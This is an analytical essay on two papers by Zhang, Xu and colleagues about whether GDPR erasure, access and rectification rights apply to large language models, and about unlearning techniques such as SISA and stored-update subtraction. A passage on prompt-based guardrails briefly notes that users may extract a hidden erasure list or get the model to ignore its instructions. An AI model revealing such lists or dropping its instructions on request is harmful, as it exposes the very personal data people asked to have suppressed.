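# Xiwei Xu and colleagues on privacy, copyright and the right to be forgotten in generative AI

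## The two papers, their authors and the background they need

Xiwei (Sherry) Xu is a principal research scientist at Data61, the digital research arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Her field is software architecture, which means deciding what parts a large software system has, what data each part holds and what passes between them. She is best known for work on blockchains, which are ledgers that many parties keep in common and that nobody can change without the others noticing. CSIRO's *Dr Sherry Xu* lists a 2026 award for "The Blockchain as a Software Connector" and a 2025 award for earlier work on blockchain-based business processes. To someone with that training, a privacy request looks like a design question, because deleting a person's data requires knowing where the copies are and whether the system allows them to be removed.

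Xu co-wrote two short papers on such questions about generative AI, systems that produce text or images after training on vast amounts of existing material. Dawen (David) Zhang, of Data61 and the Australian National University, led both. The first, *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues, 2023), is about whether the right to have personal data deleted extends to the models behind chatbots, and how a company could honour it. The team posted it on the preprint server arXiv in July 2023 and kept revising it until June 2024. The journal *AI and Ethics* then published it, and CSIRO dates it 2025. Xu is the last of its seven authors.

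Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2023) released the second paper in November 2023 as *Navigating Privacy and Copyright Challenges Across the Data Lifecycle of Generative AI*. They renamed it *Privacy and Copyright Protection in Generative AI* for CAIN, a conference on AI engineering (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2024), where it had a ten-minute slot in Lisbon on 14 April 2024. Xu is fourth of the nine authors, five of whom also worked on the first paper. We can't tell from the order of names who contributed which ideas, so the claims in both papers are attributed to the group.

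Neither paper reports a systematic experiment, so their value depends on whether they describe the law and the technology correctly. The first explains the law, compares language models with search engines and groups the available techniques by type, without trying to list them all. Its own evidence is a few ChatGPT screenshots with the names masked. The second describes a problem and argues that each of the usual remedies addresses only part of it: differential privacy (adding noise during training so that no single record stands out), machine unlearning (removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model) and data poisoning (planting material that spoils unauthorised training).

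### Google Spain

The right to be forgotten became famous through *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), a judgment of the European Union's highest court, the CJEU. In early 1998, two pages of La Vanguardia, a widely read Catalan daily newspaper, carried notices of a property auction held in proceedings to recover social security debts from Mario Costeja González. By 2010, a Google search for his name returned links to those pages, although the proceedings had ended years before. On 5 March 2010 he complained to the Spanish data protection agency, the AEPD, asking that the newspaper remove or alter the pages and that Google stop showing them in its results.

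The agency dismissed the complaint against the newspaper because a government ministry had ordered the notices to give the auction the widest publicity and attract bidders. It upheld the complaint against Google. Google challenged that decision in Spain's National High Court, which referred questions of EU law to the CJEU.

Zhang and colleagues instead write that Costeja González asked both the newspaper and Google to remove his name and that "both authorities rejected the request". That misdescribes the regulator's decision, since the AEPD sided with him against Google. They may mean the two companies. According to inimoigustegiid.ee's *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v. Agencia Española de Protección de Datos*, he first approached the newspaper, in 2009, and it refused; he then tried Google and got no satisfactory response. The slip is small, but it obscures the most instructive feature of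 the case, which is that the same true statement could lawfully stay on the newspaper's page and still have to be removed from a list of search results.

Google argued that it neither "processes" personal data in the legal sense nor controls it, because it handles all web content alike and does not know which parts are personal data. The CJEU rejected both claims. A search engine collects, records, organises, stores and discloses information, and the 1995 directive then in force named each of those operations as processing. They counted as processing even though Google did not separate personal data from the rest. The directive defined a controller as whoever determines "the purposes and means" of the processing. Google decides why and how its search engine runs, so it is responsible for that processing, separately from the newspaper. It remains responsible even if a publisher could have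 opted out of crawling and did not.

The Court then considered whether legitimate interest could justify the processing. This ground allows an organisation to process data without consent where it or a third party has a legitimate need to, unless the person's own interests or rights outweigh that need. Google's commercial interest was not enough by itself to justify such a serious interference. The public's interest in finding the information carried more weight, but a search on a name gathers scattered information into a "more or less detailed profile" of someone. The Court held that the person's rights generally prevail, and that the person need not prove any harm. A role in public life can justify the opposite result. Accurate data that a company began to process lawfully can also become unlawful to process later, once time has made it irrelevant. Sixteen years had passed since the notices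 were published, and the Court saw no special public interest in them, though it left the Spanish court to confirm that.

The ruling concerns links in the results of a search for a person's name. The page itself can stay up, and whether a link is removed depends on the weighing of interests. This is narrower than the description by Zhang and colleagues, who write that the ruling required the search engine to remove individuals' personal data on request. The 1995 directive already provided for erasure where processing broke the rules, and the judgment made clear that people could use it against a search engine. According to a paper by Google staff that Zhang and colleagues cite, Google processed 3,231,694 requests between May 2014 and May 2019, most often targeting news, government, social media and directory sites.

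### The rights in the GDPR

In 2016 the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive. The GDPR kept the idea of a controller, which ISW Legal's *Article 4 — Definitions* describes as the one who decides "the why and how of processing". Personal data is still any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whom the law calls the data subject. Chapter III, *Rights of the data subject*, contains the four rights the first paper relies on.

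The right to be informed comes first (Articles 13 and 14). A company that collects data directly from someone must tell them at that moment who it is, why it wants the data and on what legal basis. A company that gets the data elsewhere, as anyone who copies web pages in bulk does, normally has at most a month to tell them, and must also disclose the source. It doesn't have to inform people if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, provided it protects their interests in other ways, such as making the information public. Zhang and colleagues describe the duty but leave out this exception, which a developer who had gathered text about millions of strangers would surely invoke.

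The right of access (Article 15) lets people find out whether a controller is processing their data and, if so, obtain a copy, along with the purposes of the processing, the recipients of the data and whatever the controller knows about its source. Without access, people will struggle to say what an organisation should delete. The right to rectification (Article 16) lets them have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data filled in.

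Article 17 is headed "Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')". A person can demand deletion on any of six grounds:

- the controller no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected them;
- the person has withdrawn the consent on which the processing rested, and no other legal ground exists;
- the person has objected to the processing and no overriding grounds support it;
- the controller processed the data unlawfully;
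- some other law requires deletion;
- the controller collected the data in offering online services to a child.

The right to erasure has five exceptions, although Zhang and colleagues count four. It does not apply where the processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, for legal claims, or for archiving, research or statistics that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair. A controller that has published the data must also take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers about the request.

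The third ground connects erasure to legitimate interest, and it goes further than the directive applied in *Google Spain*. Under the directive, a person who objected had to show compelling reasons of their own. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, they only have to point to their particular situation, and the burden moves to the controller, which must stop processing the data unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds for continuing.

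Article 17 requires erasure "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. Zhang and colleagues treat this as about a month, extendable by two more for complex cases. The figure comes from Article 12(3), which strictly speaking sets the deadline for telling the person what the controller has done about the request. It is still a fair working rule for erasure, since a controller can hardly report on action it has not taken.

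### Copyright and fair use

Data protection law protects the person a text is about, while copyright protects whoever owns the text. Both can apply to a magazine profile, and the magazine's permission to use it does not waive the subject's data protection rights.

The background for copyright is American law. Section 106 of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Law of the United States* gives the owner of a work six exclusive rights: to reproduce the work, prepare derivative works from it, distribute copies to the public, perform it publicly, display it publicly and, for sound recordings, perform them publicly by digital audio transmission. The sixth right does not give owners a general right over sending works across the internet.

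All six are subject to fair use, in section 107. The statute names criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as examples of purposes for which unlicensed copying may be fair. A court then considers four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the copyrighted work;
- how much of the work the user took, and how substantial that part was;
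- the effect on the market for the work or on its value.

The statute has no formula for combining the four factors and sets no percentage that is safe to copy. This makes fair use hard to build into software, because even though an engineer can write a rule that excludes every unlicensed work, no rule can reliably predict how a court will weigh the factors for a use that nobody has litigated.

### What a model keeps of its training text

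A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Much of its training text comes from the open internet. Zhang and colleagues note that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 60% of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3, and that social media conversations made up half of the training data for Google's PaLM.

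Training consists of guessing the next word, over and over. (Strictly the unit is a token, a word or a piece of one.) Given "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every word it knows. If it gave the true next word, "Paris", the probability p, its error is −log p. That is zero when p is 1, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. The training program works out how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

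new weights = old weights − step size × slope of the error

The program repeats this across the whole collection of text. Developers then use human judgements of the model's answers to adjust it further, so that it can follow instructions as well as continue text.

Because of this arithmetic, nobody can simply look up a document in the weights and delete it. Each document changes a great many weights, and all the other documents change the same ones. The program also calculates each step from the weights that earlier steps left behind. If one article had been left out, every later step would have come out slightly differently, so there is no fixed quantity to subtract. A search engine's index, by contrast, has entries that point to particular pages, and its operator can delete one.

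The model may still have kept some of what it was trained on. In Trend, Zhang and Rakotoarivelo (2023), an article for CSIRO, Thierry Rakotoarivelo explains that language models cannot store specific personal data or documents. This is right about how the models are built, but it understates what people can get out of them. Zhang's example in the same article is that any Australian knows what follows "Aussie, Aussie, Aussie". People in a sports crowd can repeat the words exactly without having a document that contains them.

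Memorisation is a model's retention of training data in a form that it can reproduce. Zhang and colleagues point out that this data can include personal data, and that companies may miss some of it when they try to remove it before training. Hallucination is a model's generation of false content, which need not appear in its training data. Models produce both memorised and hallucinated text by the same next-word procedure. A model that has learned how biographies usually go can supply a plausible employer or birthplace for someone it has learned very little about, and nothing in the procedure marks that sentence as different from a memorised one. Zhang and colleagues even call hallucination a feature of the design, not a bug.

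Zhang and colleagues use the term in-model data for personal data that someone can extract from a trained model, whether memorised or hallucinated. They came across a case that seems to mix memorised and hallucinated data. They had asked ChatGPT to format a text about one person, and it did so but added a paragraph about a second person whom the prompt had never mentioned. When they then asked about the second person by name, ChatGPT replied that it could find no information about her. They masked the names, so outsiders cannot check which parts of the paragraph were true, and one exchange with a 2023 chatbot doesn't show how often this happens. But it does show that searching for your own name, which is how Costeja González found his auction notices, can miss what a model will produce about you in answer to somebody else.

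## Does the right to be forgotten apply to a language model?

Zhang and colleagues use *Google Spain* to argue that the right to be forgotten applies to language models. Like search engines, these models take in text from the open web, and people use them to find information. A company that trains a model has its own interests in the text, separate from those of the original publishers, so it is a controller and owes people the rights in the GDPR. The company could claim a legitimate interest such as research. But OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview" and Google called its chatbot Bard an "experiment", and neither label made the product less commercial. Zhang and colleagues add that a person's request can override even a real research interest.

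Xu and colleagues' conclusion is sounder than their argument for it. The comparison with search engines supports the conclusion less than they suppose, and they misread the judgment when they move from that comparison to "controller".

### The comparison with search engines

The authors also point out that the two technologies were merging, since Microsoft had put a language model into Bing and Google had connected Bard to search. They still see two differences. A search engine indexes pages while a model predicts words, and people talk to a chatbot over several turns instead of typing a few keywords into a search box. Zhang went further in the CSIRO article by Trend and colleagues, calling a language model "more like a text generator than a search engine" because its answers do not come from a searchable database.

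The GDPR covers anyone who processes personal data, so the right to be forgotten can apply to ChatGPT's developer whether or not ChatGPT resembles a search engine like Google. A developer who copies web pages in bulk is processing personal data long before any model exists. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's national regulators, took this position in July 2026 in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The EDPB counts extracting, cleaning, structuring and storing personal data as processing.

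The resemblance matters more for deciding how much the law requires. The GDPR prohibits processing especially sensitive data, such as data about a person's health, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless a specific exemption applies. A search engine's operator cannot know in advance which indexed pages contain such data. In *GC and Others* (2019), the CJEU therefore held that the prohibition binds the operator only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, this means the prohibition applies when someone asks the operator to review a result that appears in a search for their name.

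The EDPB thinks this reasoning can extend to scraping for AI if the activity resembles a search engine's in relevant ways. The developer must have collected sensitive data only incidentally, despite trying to avoid it, and must have been unable to tell beforehand what it would collect. It must also filter its sources, delete sensitive data from its datasets once it finds them, test whether people can extract such data from the model, and monitor the model's output. Zhang and colleagues use the comparison with search engines to bring developers under the law, but they do not discuss the argument for leniency that it also gives developers.

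### Who the controller is

The CJEU held Google to be a controller because Google determined the purposes and means of its own processing. Zhang and colleagues instead say the Court found search engines to be controllers because their processing has "different legitimate interests and consequences" from the publishers'. The Court discussed those differences later in the judgment, when it explained that someone might win against a search engine and lose against the newspaper because the interests behind the two kinds of processing, and the consequences for that person, may differ. When Zhang and colleagues apply this reasoning to language models, they also write of consequences for the publishers, whereas the Court was concerned with the data subject.

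The argument is easy to repair, because a company that decides to train a model, chooses the data and settles what the model is for has determined the purposes and means. This test also gives the right result in some cases where a test based on differing interests would not. Suppose a developer pays a contractor to scrape the web to its specifications. The contractor's interest is its fee, which differs from the publishers' interests, yet the EDPB would normally treat the contractor as a processor (someone who handles data on another's behalf) and the developer as the controller. If the developer instead obtains a dataset that someone else has already scraped, each is responsible for its own processing. Two companies that plan the scraping and the model together are jointly responsible.

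Xu and colleagues are right that a research label changes nothing, but they give too much weight to commercial purpose. The EDPB accepts that developing a conversational agent to assist users can be a legitimate interest. A company with a commercial product will find it harder to use the GDPR's exception for research, but it can still try to show that it needs the personal data and that people's rights do not outweigh its interest.

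Two of the Board's examples show how that weighing can come out. An organisation that collects voice recordings from the internet to sell a voice generator, without protecting the data or limiting misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. A developer of a text system generally can if it uses only freely accessible material that people have manifestly made public themselves, leaves out copyrighted work whose owners have objected, limits memorisation, names its sources and helps people exercise their rights. The big web crawls of 2023 probably don't fit the second description.

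A request does not automatically override the developer's interest. An objection under Article 21 puts the burden of proof on the controller, but the controller can still meet it.

### Chat history and in-model data

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two places where a chatbot company may hold personal data. One is the user's chat history. People tell chatbots a good deal about themselves over a long conversation, and the researchers mention users who had asked ChatGPT for medical advice. The company can look up, copy and delete this history like any other stored record.

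Xu and colleagues say that a company must have consent before it trains on chats. This is too strict as a general rule, since legitimate interest is also a possible basis and the GDPR does not rank one above the other. Their case is stronger for the medical conversations, because using health data requires one of the special exemptions, and explicit consent is the obvious one. However, withdrawing consent has a limited effect once a company has trained a model on a conversation, because deleting the stored copy does not remove what the model has memorised from it, which is now in-model data.

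In-model data is the harder case. It includes memorised data, which came from the training text, and hallucinated data, which may have no source. Both can be personal data, since the GDPR's definition does not require the information to be true. Otherwise, the right to have personal data corrected would have little point. But when a false statement appears only because someone asks for it, it isn't obvious that the model held it beforehand, and this raises the question of whether a model contains personal data at all.

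### Does a model contain personal data?

In July 2024, the data protection commissioner of Hamburg, Germany, published a discussion paper arguing that the right to be forgotten does not apply to a language model. The commissioner reasoned that a model splits text into tokens and stores numerical relations between them, and that none of these numbers is information about anyone. On this view, training on personal data must still be lawful, and people can exercise their rights over what goes into a chatbot and what comes out, but not over the model itself.

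Thierry Rakotoarivelo said something similar in the CSIRO article a year earlier, when he explained that language models cannot store specific personal data. That claim is hard to reconcile with his colleagues' paper, which has a term for the personal data in a model and several pages on how to remove it. Rakotoarivelo did not write that paper, but Trend and colleagues introduce him as co-author of a different one, on machine unlearning, which would have little purpose if models retained no information from their training data.

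The Irish regulator put the matter to the EDPB in September 2024, noting that national regulators had no common position. The answer came that December. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, where it takes a mathematical form, and someone may still be able to get it out. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely:

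- that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods;
- that anyone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

The test for "very unlikely" (the Board's word is "insignificant") covers all the methods that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Regulators must apply it to each model separately, and the company has to supply the evidence. A model fails the test, and so is not anonymous, if a developer has tuned it on a person's recordings to imitate their voice, or built it to answer questions about specific people with personal data from its training. If a model passes and running it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, even if the developer broke the law in training it.

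The EDPB has the better argument about memorised data. Like a model, a compressed file has no legible telephone numbers in it, but it still contains them if ordinary software can recover them. The EDPB makes much the same point when it writes that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. Hamburg's view fits hallucinated data better. If a model generates a false birthplace for someone who barely appears in its training data, there may be no stored fact to erase, and it makes more sense to apply the law to the output. Zhang and colleagues call both kinds "in-model data", which is convenient for describing what a user sees but hides this difference.

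If Hamburg is right, a company that reliably stops its chatbot from producing a person's data has done everything that person can ask. On the Board's view, the model may still contain the data even though a filter keeps it out of the chatbot's answers.

In *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025), Dimitri Staufer tested whether a model associates a fact with a named person by comparing the true answer with false ones. For example, the test can compare possible endings to "[Name] was born in". If the model assigns the real town a higher probability (a lower −log p, the loss used in training) than other plausible towns, and still does so when the wording changes, that is evidence of an association. Staufer ran the test for 200 people on 15 models of up to 70 billion weights. The associations were stronger in larger models and for people with a larger presence on the web.

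The method has limits that matter for a legal request. The tester must already know the fact, so the method can confirm a suspicion but will not reveal anything the person hadn't thought of. A model can also guess well, for example by inferring nationality from a surname. Still, the method provides much better evidence than asking the chatbot what information it has.

### Access

People can roughly exercise the right of access on a search engine by typing in their own name. For a language model, Zhang and colleagues see two ways to do this, inspecting the training data or prompting the model, and neither is reliable. Companies often keep their training data secret, and a prompt returns only one of the many answers the model could give.

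Their example of the second problem, from the paper's September 2023 version, is the exchange in which ChatGPT added a paragraph about a woman nobody had mentioned. When asked about her by name, it found nothing and suggested that she might be a private individual. A company that answered access requests by asking its own chatbot about the person by name would have told her that it held nothing. The exchange does not prove that the model had memorised anything about her, but it does show that the reply "I couldn't find any information" is no evidence that the model holds none.

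Developers also have a legal answer to access requests that the paper omits. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller that has no need to identify people does not have to gather extra information just to respond to them. The EDPB explains that the rights in Articles 15 to 20, which include access, rectification and erasure, then apply only if the person supplies enough information to identify their data. The web address of a page about them might be enough. The Board recommends that developers publish a searchable list of the addresses they have scraped, with dates. People could then check whether a page about them went into the training set, but not what the model kept of it.

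### Erasure and the one-month deadline

Someone can remove a search result by taking down the original page, or the search engine's operator can delist the link and leave the page up. Zhang and colleagues find no equivalent of either method for a language model. Deleting a document from the training data has no effect on the model until the company retrains it.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the delay from retraining with LLaMA, which Meta trained between December 2022 and February 2023. They write that this "far exceeds" the month or so that the GDPR allows. But those dates fit a training run of anywhere from 32 to 90 days, and a controller can extend the deadline by two months for complex requests. A single retraining could therefore just about meet the extended deadline.

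Retraining can't keep up with a steady stream of erasure requests. Suppose a company trains a new model every three months, starting each run as soon as the last one ends. Someone who asks for erasure on the first day of a run waits six months, three for that run to finish and three for the next. Someone who asks on the last day waits three. The average wait is four and a half months, even with continuous retraining. Google's figures for search work out to nearly 1,800 requests a day, so no company could retrain separately for each one.

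Xu and colleagues suggest that the law may have to make trade-offs, because erasing data within a month "might be impossible to achieve", but they also insist that technology should not erode people's rights. They don't say which should take priority. The EDPB agreed in 2026 that personal data "cannot be easily deleted" from a trained model with current technology, and the National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praised the Board's unusual candour. The Board listed this difficulty among the consequences for data subjects. The heavier those consequences, the less likely it is that a developer can rely on legitimate interest to scrape the data, so a company that argues it cannot remove the data is also giving a reason why it should not have collected it.

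### Rectification and false statements

When a web page is corrected, a search engine that links to it can pick up the correction. Zhang and colleagues consider correction about as hard as erasure for a language model, and harder still for hallucinations, since an attempt to remove one may produce others. They cite *TU and RE v Google* (2022), in which the CJEU held that a search engine must delist a page if a person shows that a significant part of the information about them is manifestly inaccurate, even without a prior ruling against the publisher. When a chatbot invents a claim, there is no page to delist, so the ruling does not apply straightforwardly, but it does establish that a company can have duties over false statements it did not write.

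For generative AI, the EDPB applies the GDPR's accuracy principle to output as well as input. If a developer expects its model to produce personal data once it is on the market, that output must comply with the principle. This standard is hard to meet because the model writes true and false sentences by the same procedure.

In April 2024 the Austrian campaign group noyb complained to the country's regulator that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block data when a prompt contained the person's name but could not correct the date. Blocking is a poor substitute for correction for people in public life, who may well want the chatbot to keep answering questions about them, accurately.

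### The law in late 2026

The EDPB's scraping guidelines are a draft, which was open for comment until 30 October 2026. The EDPB adopted them on 7 July along with draft guidelines on anonymisation, according to Secure Privacy's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for generative AI* (2026). The anonymisation guidelines bear on when data, and so perhaps a model, falls outside the GDPR.

A larger change may come from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. One of them, Article 88c, would write into the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. At first, the member states explicitly opposed the article in their draft of 15 April 2026, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. In September, the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus*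 (2026) complained that the idea now appeared only in a recital, part of the explanatory preamble. But on 21 October the member states agreed a negotiating position that restores the article as 88bis.

Sources disagree about how much the new article would change. Developers already rely on legitimate interest, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes the article as settling a point that had been legally contested. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that processing "in the context of AI" would automatically become lawful. That looks overstated if the article works through Article 6(1)(f), as KIberblick reports, because that provision requires weighing interests. The right to object would also remain, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). noyb is right that naming safeguards in the text adds nothing if they would apply anyway, but this also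 means that people would not lose those protections.

The amendment would mainly affect which ground a person relies on to seek erasure. It would be harder to demand erasure on the ground that the training was unlawful, and more would depend on an objection under Article 21. The member states' position keeps the current definition of personal data, rejecting the Commission's proposal to narrow it, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The test in Opinion 28/2024 would therefore still determine whether a model contains personal data. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations on a final text can begin only after that.

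## What it means for a model to forget

A company that says it has erased someone's data from a model could mean any of these things:

- the data never shaped the model, because the company trained it without that data;
- the data did shape the model, but the company has since changed the weights to remove its influence;
- the system no longer outputs the data, whatever the weights retain.

Training is partly random, because the program starts from random weights and shuffles the text, so the same collection can produce many different models. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore define exact removal in terms of probabilities. A method qualifies if it is as likely to produce any given model as training without the deleted record would have been. Approximate removal allows a small gap. In the definition used by Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2024),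 in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, the following must hold for every set M of possible models:

Pr(unlearned model is in M) ≤ e^ε × Pr(retrained model is in M) + δ

The same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is close to zero, any outcome can be at most about 10.5% more likely after unlearning than after retraining. If both ε and δ are zero, the removal is exact.

Zhang and colleagues discuss four families of techniques. Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from each record during training. Machine unlearning is applied after a deletion request. Exact methods produce a model that the record never influenced, while approximate methods try to remove its influence from the existing weights. Model editing and guardrails mostly change what the system outputs, so Zhang and colleagues call them band-aid approaches.

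### Removing the page or delisting the link

Xu and colleagues base the distinction between unlearning and band-aids on search engines. Unlearning is like removing the source web page, because it deals with the data where it is stored, while a band-aid is like delisting the link.

This comparison makes band-aids look better than they are. Google couldn't take down the newspaper's pages, so Costeja González could only ask it to delist them. A chatbot company, however, controls both the filter and the model behind it. If the model contains personal data, a company that only adds a filter is more like a newspaper that keeps an article on its site but hides it from the site's search.

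### Differential privacy

Differential privacy uses the same kind of inequality, but it compares training on data that includes a record with training on data that leaves it out. The developer adds noise so that neither is much more likely than the other to produce any given model. Zhang and colleagues consider this promising for language models. They cite an experiment by Yue and others in which models trained this way remained competitive at generating synthetic text.

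Differential privacy does not amount to forgetting. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that any ε above zero leaves each record some influence on the model, whereas erasure requires none. If ε were zero, no record could affect the model, so it would learn nothing. The guarantee also usually covers one record at a time, while a person may appear in thousands. Differential privacy is better seen as a way to reduce memorisation, so that there is less to erase later.

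### Exact unlearning

Bourtoule and colleagues introduced the standard exact method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). The developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers by a vote. Within each shard, the developer divides the data into slices and adds them to training one at a time, saving a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) after each one.

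Suppose a developer splits 1,000 records into 5 shards of 200, and each shard into 5 slices of 40. Each shard has its own model, which trains on 40 records, then 80, 120, 160 and 200. If each model goes through the records once at each step, it processes 600 records, counting repeats. The five models together process 3,000, as much work as three passes over the whole dataset.

Suppose someone asks the developer to delete a record in the third slice of one shard. The other four models were not trained on it, so they stay as they are. For the affected model, the developer loads the checkpoint saved before the third slice and repeats the remaining steps without the record. These steps cover 119, 159 and 199 records, or 477 record-passes, which is about 16% of the work of full training. The amount of retraining depends on which slice held the record, ranging from 199 record-passes for the last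 slice (about a fifteenth of full training) to 595 for the first (about a fifth).

The savings shrink as deletion requests accumulate, because the requests soon affect every shard. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than three requests per shard, or fewer than 15 in this example. Using 20 shards of 50 slices, they handled 8 requests on a dataset of purchases 4.63 times faster than by retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, they handled 39 requests only 1.36 times faster, and top-five accuracy (how often the right answer is among the model's top five guesses) fell by 19.45 points. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced that drop to about two points.

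SISA is poorly suited to chatbots. It combines its models' answers by vote, which works for choosing between a few labels. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) had to replace the vote for models that generate data, so it pooled their samples. A chatbot could instead average the models' probabilities for the next word, but the company would have to run every model for every word, and each model would have learned from only a fraction of the text. In *Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP* (2022), a version of SISA for language tasks did much worse than an ordinary model when data was scarce, apparently because it overfitted to each slice.

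A shortage of data matters less to a developer that can train on much of the web. The bigger problem is that SISA relies on each record being in only one shard, but a person may be mentioned on pages in all of them. The developer would then have to retrain every model within about a month, even if it had tracked which shards those pages went into.

### Approximate unlearning

Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to adjust the weights without retraining. One estimates mathematically how the weights would have differed without the data. The other, from Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, undoes stored updates. Training changes the weights after each small batch of data. If the developer saves every change and notes which records were in which batch, it can later subtract the changes from the affected batches:

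new weights = trained weights − sum of the stored updates from batches containing the deleted record

The resulting model differs from one trained without the record. Suppose a model trains on batches 0, 1 and 2, and the developer subtracts the update from batch 1. The update from batch 2 remains, but it depends on weights that batch 1 had already changed, so some of batch 1's influence survives. The subtraction also removes whatever the model learned from the other records in batch 1. Graves and colleagues acknowledge the difference and argue that it is small when few batches are involved. Their tests used small images, including handwritten digits, and a network far smaller than a language model.

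Storage is a serious obstacle for larger models. At two bytes per weight, one update to a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, so 100,000 updates would need 14 million gigabytes. Graves and colleagues reply that storage usually costs less than retraining. But *Revisiting the Past* (2025) judges the method impractical for large language models, partly because a developer must start logging before training begins and so can't use it on a model that has already been trained without logs.

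### Whether unlearning makes models less fair

Deleting records can change how a model treats different groups, especially if some groups make more deletion requests than others. Xiwei Xu and several of her co-authors tested this in a companion study, *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023). They compared SISA, the subtraction method and ordinary retraining on three tables of data about people: US census records used to predict income, a Portuguese bank's marketing records, and criminal records used to predict reoffending. The model was a small neural network with one hidden layer.

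One of their four measures was disparate impact, which divides the rate of favourable predictions for the disadvantaged group by the rate for the advantaged group. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. If a model predicts a high income for 20% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 0.5. When the team deleted 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the training records at random, no method was clearly fairer than the others.

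They then deleted half of one group's records, from the advantaged group in some tests and the disadvantaged group in others. For SISA, they also tried putting the records most likely to be deleted in the same shards, so that fewer models needed retraining. This version had the best disparate impact in nine of ten comparisons. The test favoured this version because the team assumed that the company knows in advance which group will ask for deletion. SISA also started out up to 10% less accurate than ordinary training on the two larger datasets. We can't learn much from this about chatbots, which don't sort people into two categories.

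In the first paper, Zhang and colleagues write that SISA can be even faster if the developer arranges the shards and slices by likelihood of deletion, but that this "may come at the cost of fairness". They cite the companion study, which tested that arrangement, but its main finding was nearly the opposite, a gain in fairness. Oesterling and colleagues make a similar mistake when they cite the study as showing that unlearning can increase disparity.

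The other study the first paper cites, by Korbinian Koch and Marcus Soll, supports the warning better. According to its title, SISA "comes at the expense of minority classes". In machine learning, a minority class is a rare label and need not be a social group. Oesterling and colleagues describe the study as showing that SISA and fairness are incompatible. In their own experiments, SISA's results varied widely and were sometimes less fair than those from retraining.

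There is also evidence from language models. In *FairSISA*, Kadhe, Halimi and colleagues (2023) applied SISA to models that classify text as toxic or not. They found that it can make error rates less equal between texts that mention a sensitive topic, such as religion, and texts that don't. Adjusting the models' outputs afterwards reduced the problem. *Group-Robust Machine Unlearning* reports that a model gets worse for a group when most of the deleted data comes from that group. So the first paper's warning is reasonable, but that paper's own study is weak support for it.

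### Model editing and guardrails

Zhang and colleagues describe model editing as leaving the original model unchanged, storing corrections separately, and using both to answer. The weakness of this approach is that answers can be inconsistent. An edit might change the answer to "Where does this person work?" while the model still names the person when someone asks who works at the old employer. Other editing methods change the model's weights, so not all model editing is a band-aid. Even with those methods, replacing one association doesn't prove that the old one is gone.

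A guardrail can be as simple as an instruction in the prompt. Xu and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether one person had met another, choosing people from famous scandals, and it gave the date, place and details of the meeting. They then gave it a list of supposedly approved erasure requests, including one about the pair's relationship, and told it to comply with the GDPR. When they repeated the question, ChatGPT declined to answer, citing an approved request to remove the information.

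The model still had the information, since only the prompt had changed. From the refusal, the user could also learn that the two people had a relationship that somebody wanted forgotten. A company running such a system would have to keep a list of the facts people want erased, which Xu and colleagues suggest storing in an external database if it is long. They warn that users may be able to extract the list or get the model to ignore its instructions. Famous scandals are also awkward examples, because a real request to erase them could well fail on freedom of information grounds.

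In the 2023 version of the paper, Xu and colleagues wrote that with prompting "the data is not actually removed in accordance with the law", and that prompting should not serve as a comprehensive solution. They softened this judgment in the 2024 version, where they also cite a toolkit for building guardrails and research on persuading models to drop their restrictions.

The earlier wording is right about memorised data, at least if a model can contain such data, as the European Data Protection Board says. The softer verdict makes more sense for hallucinated data, because SISA and the subtraction method both start from a training record and an invented fact has none. Blocking the output may then be the best a company can do.

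### How well unlearning works now

Since the first paper appeared, most research on language models has moved away from both SISA and stored updates. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) surveys work up to August 2026. (Its lead author is Xiaoyu Xu, not Xiwei Xu.) Many methods train the model on examples of what it should forget, but raise its error on each example instead of lowering it.

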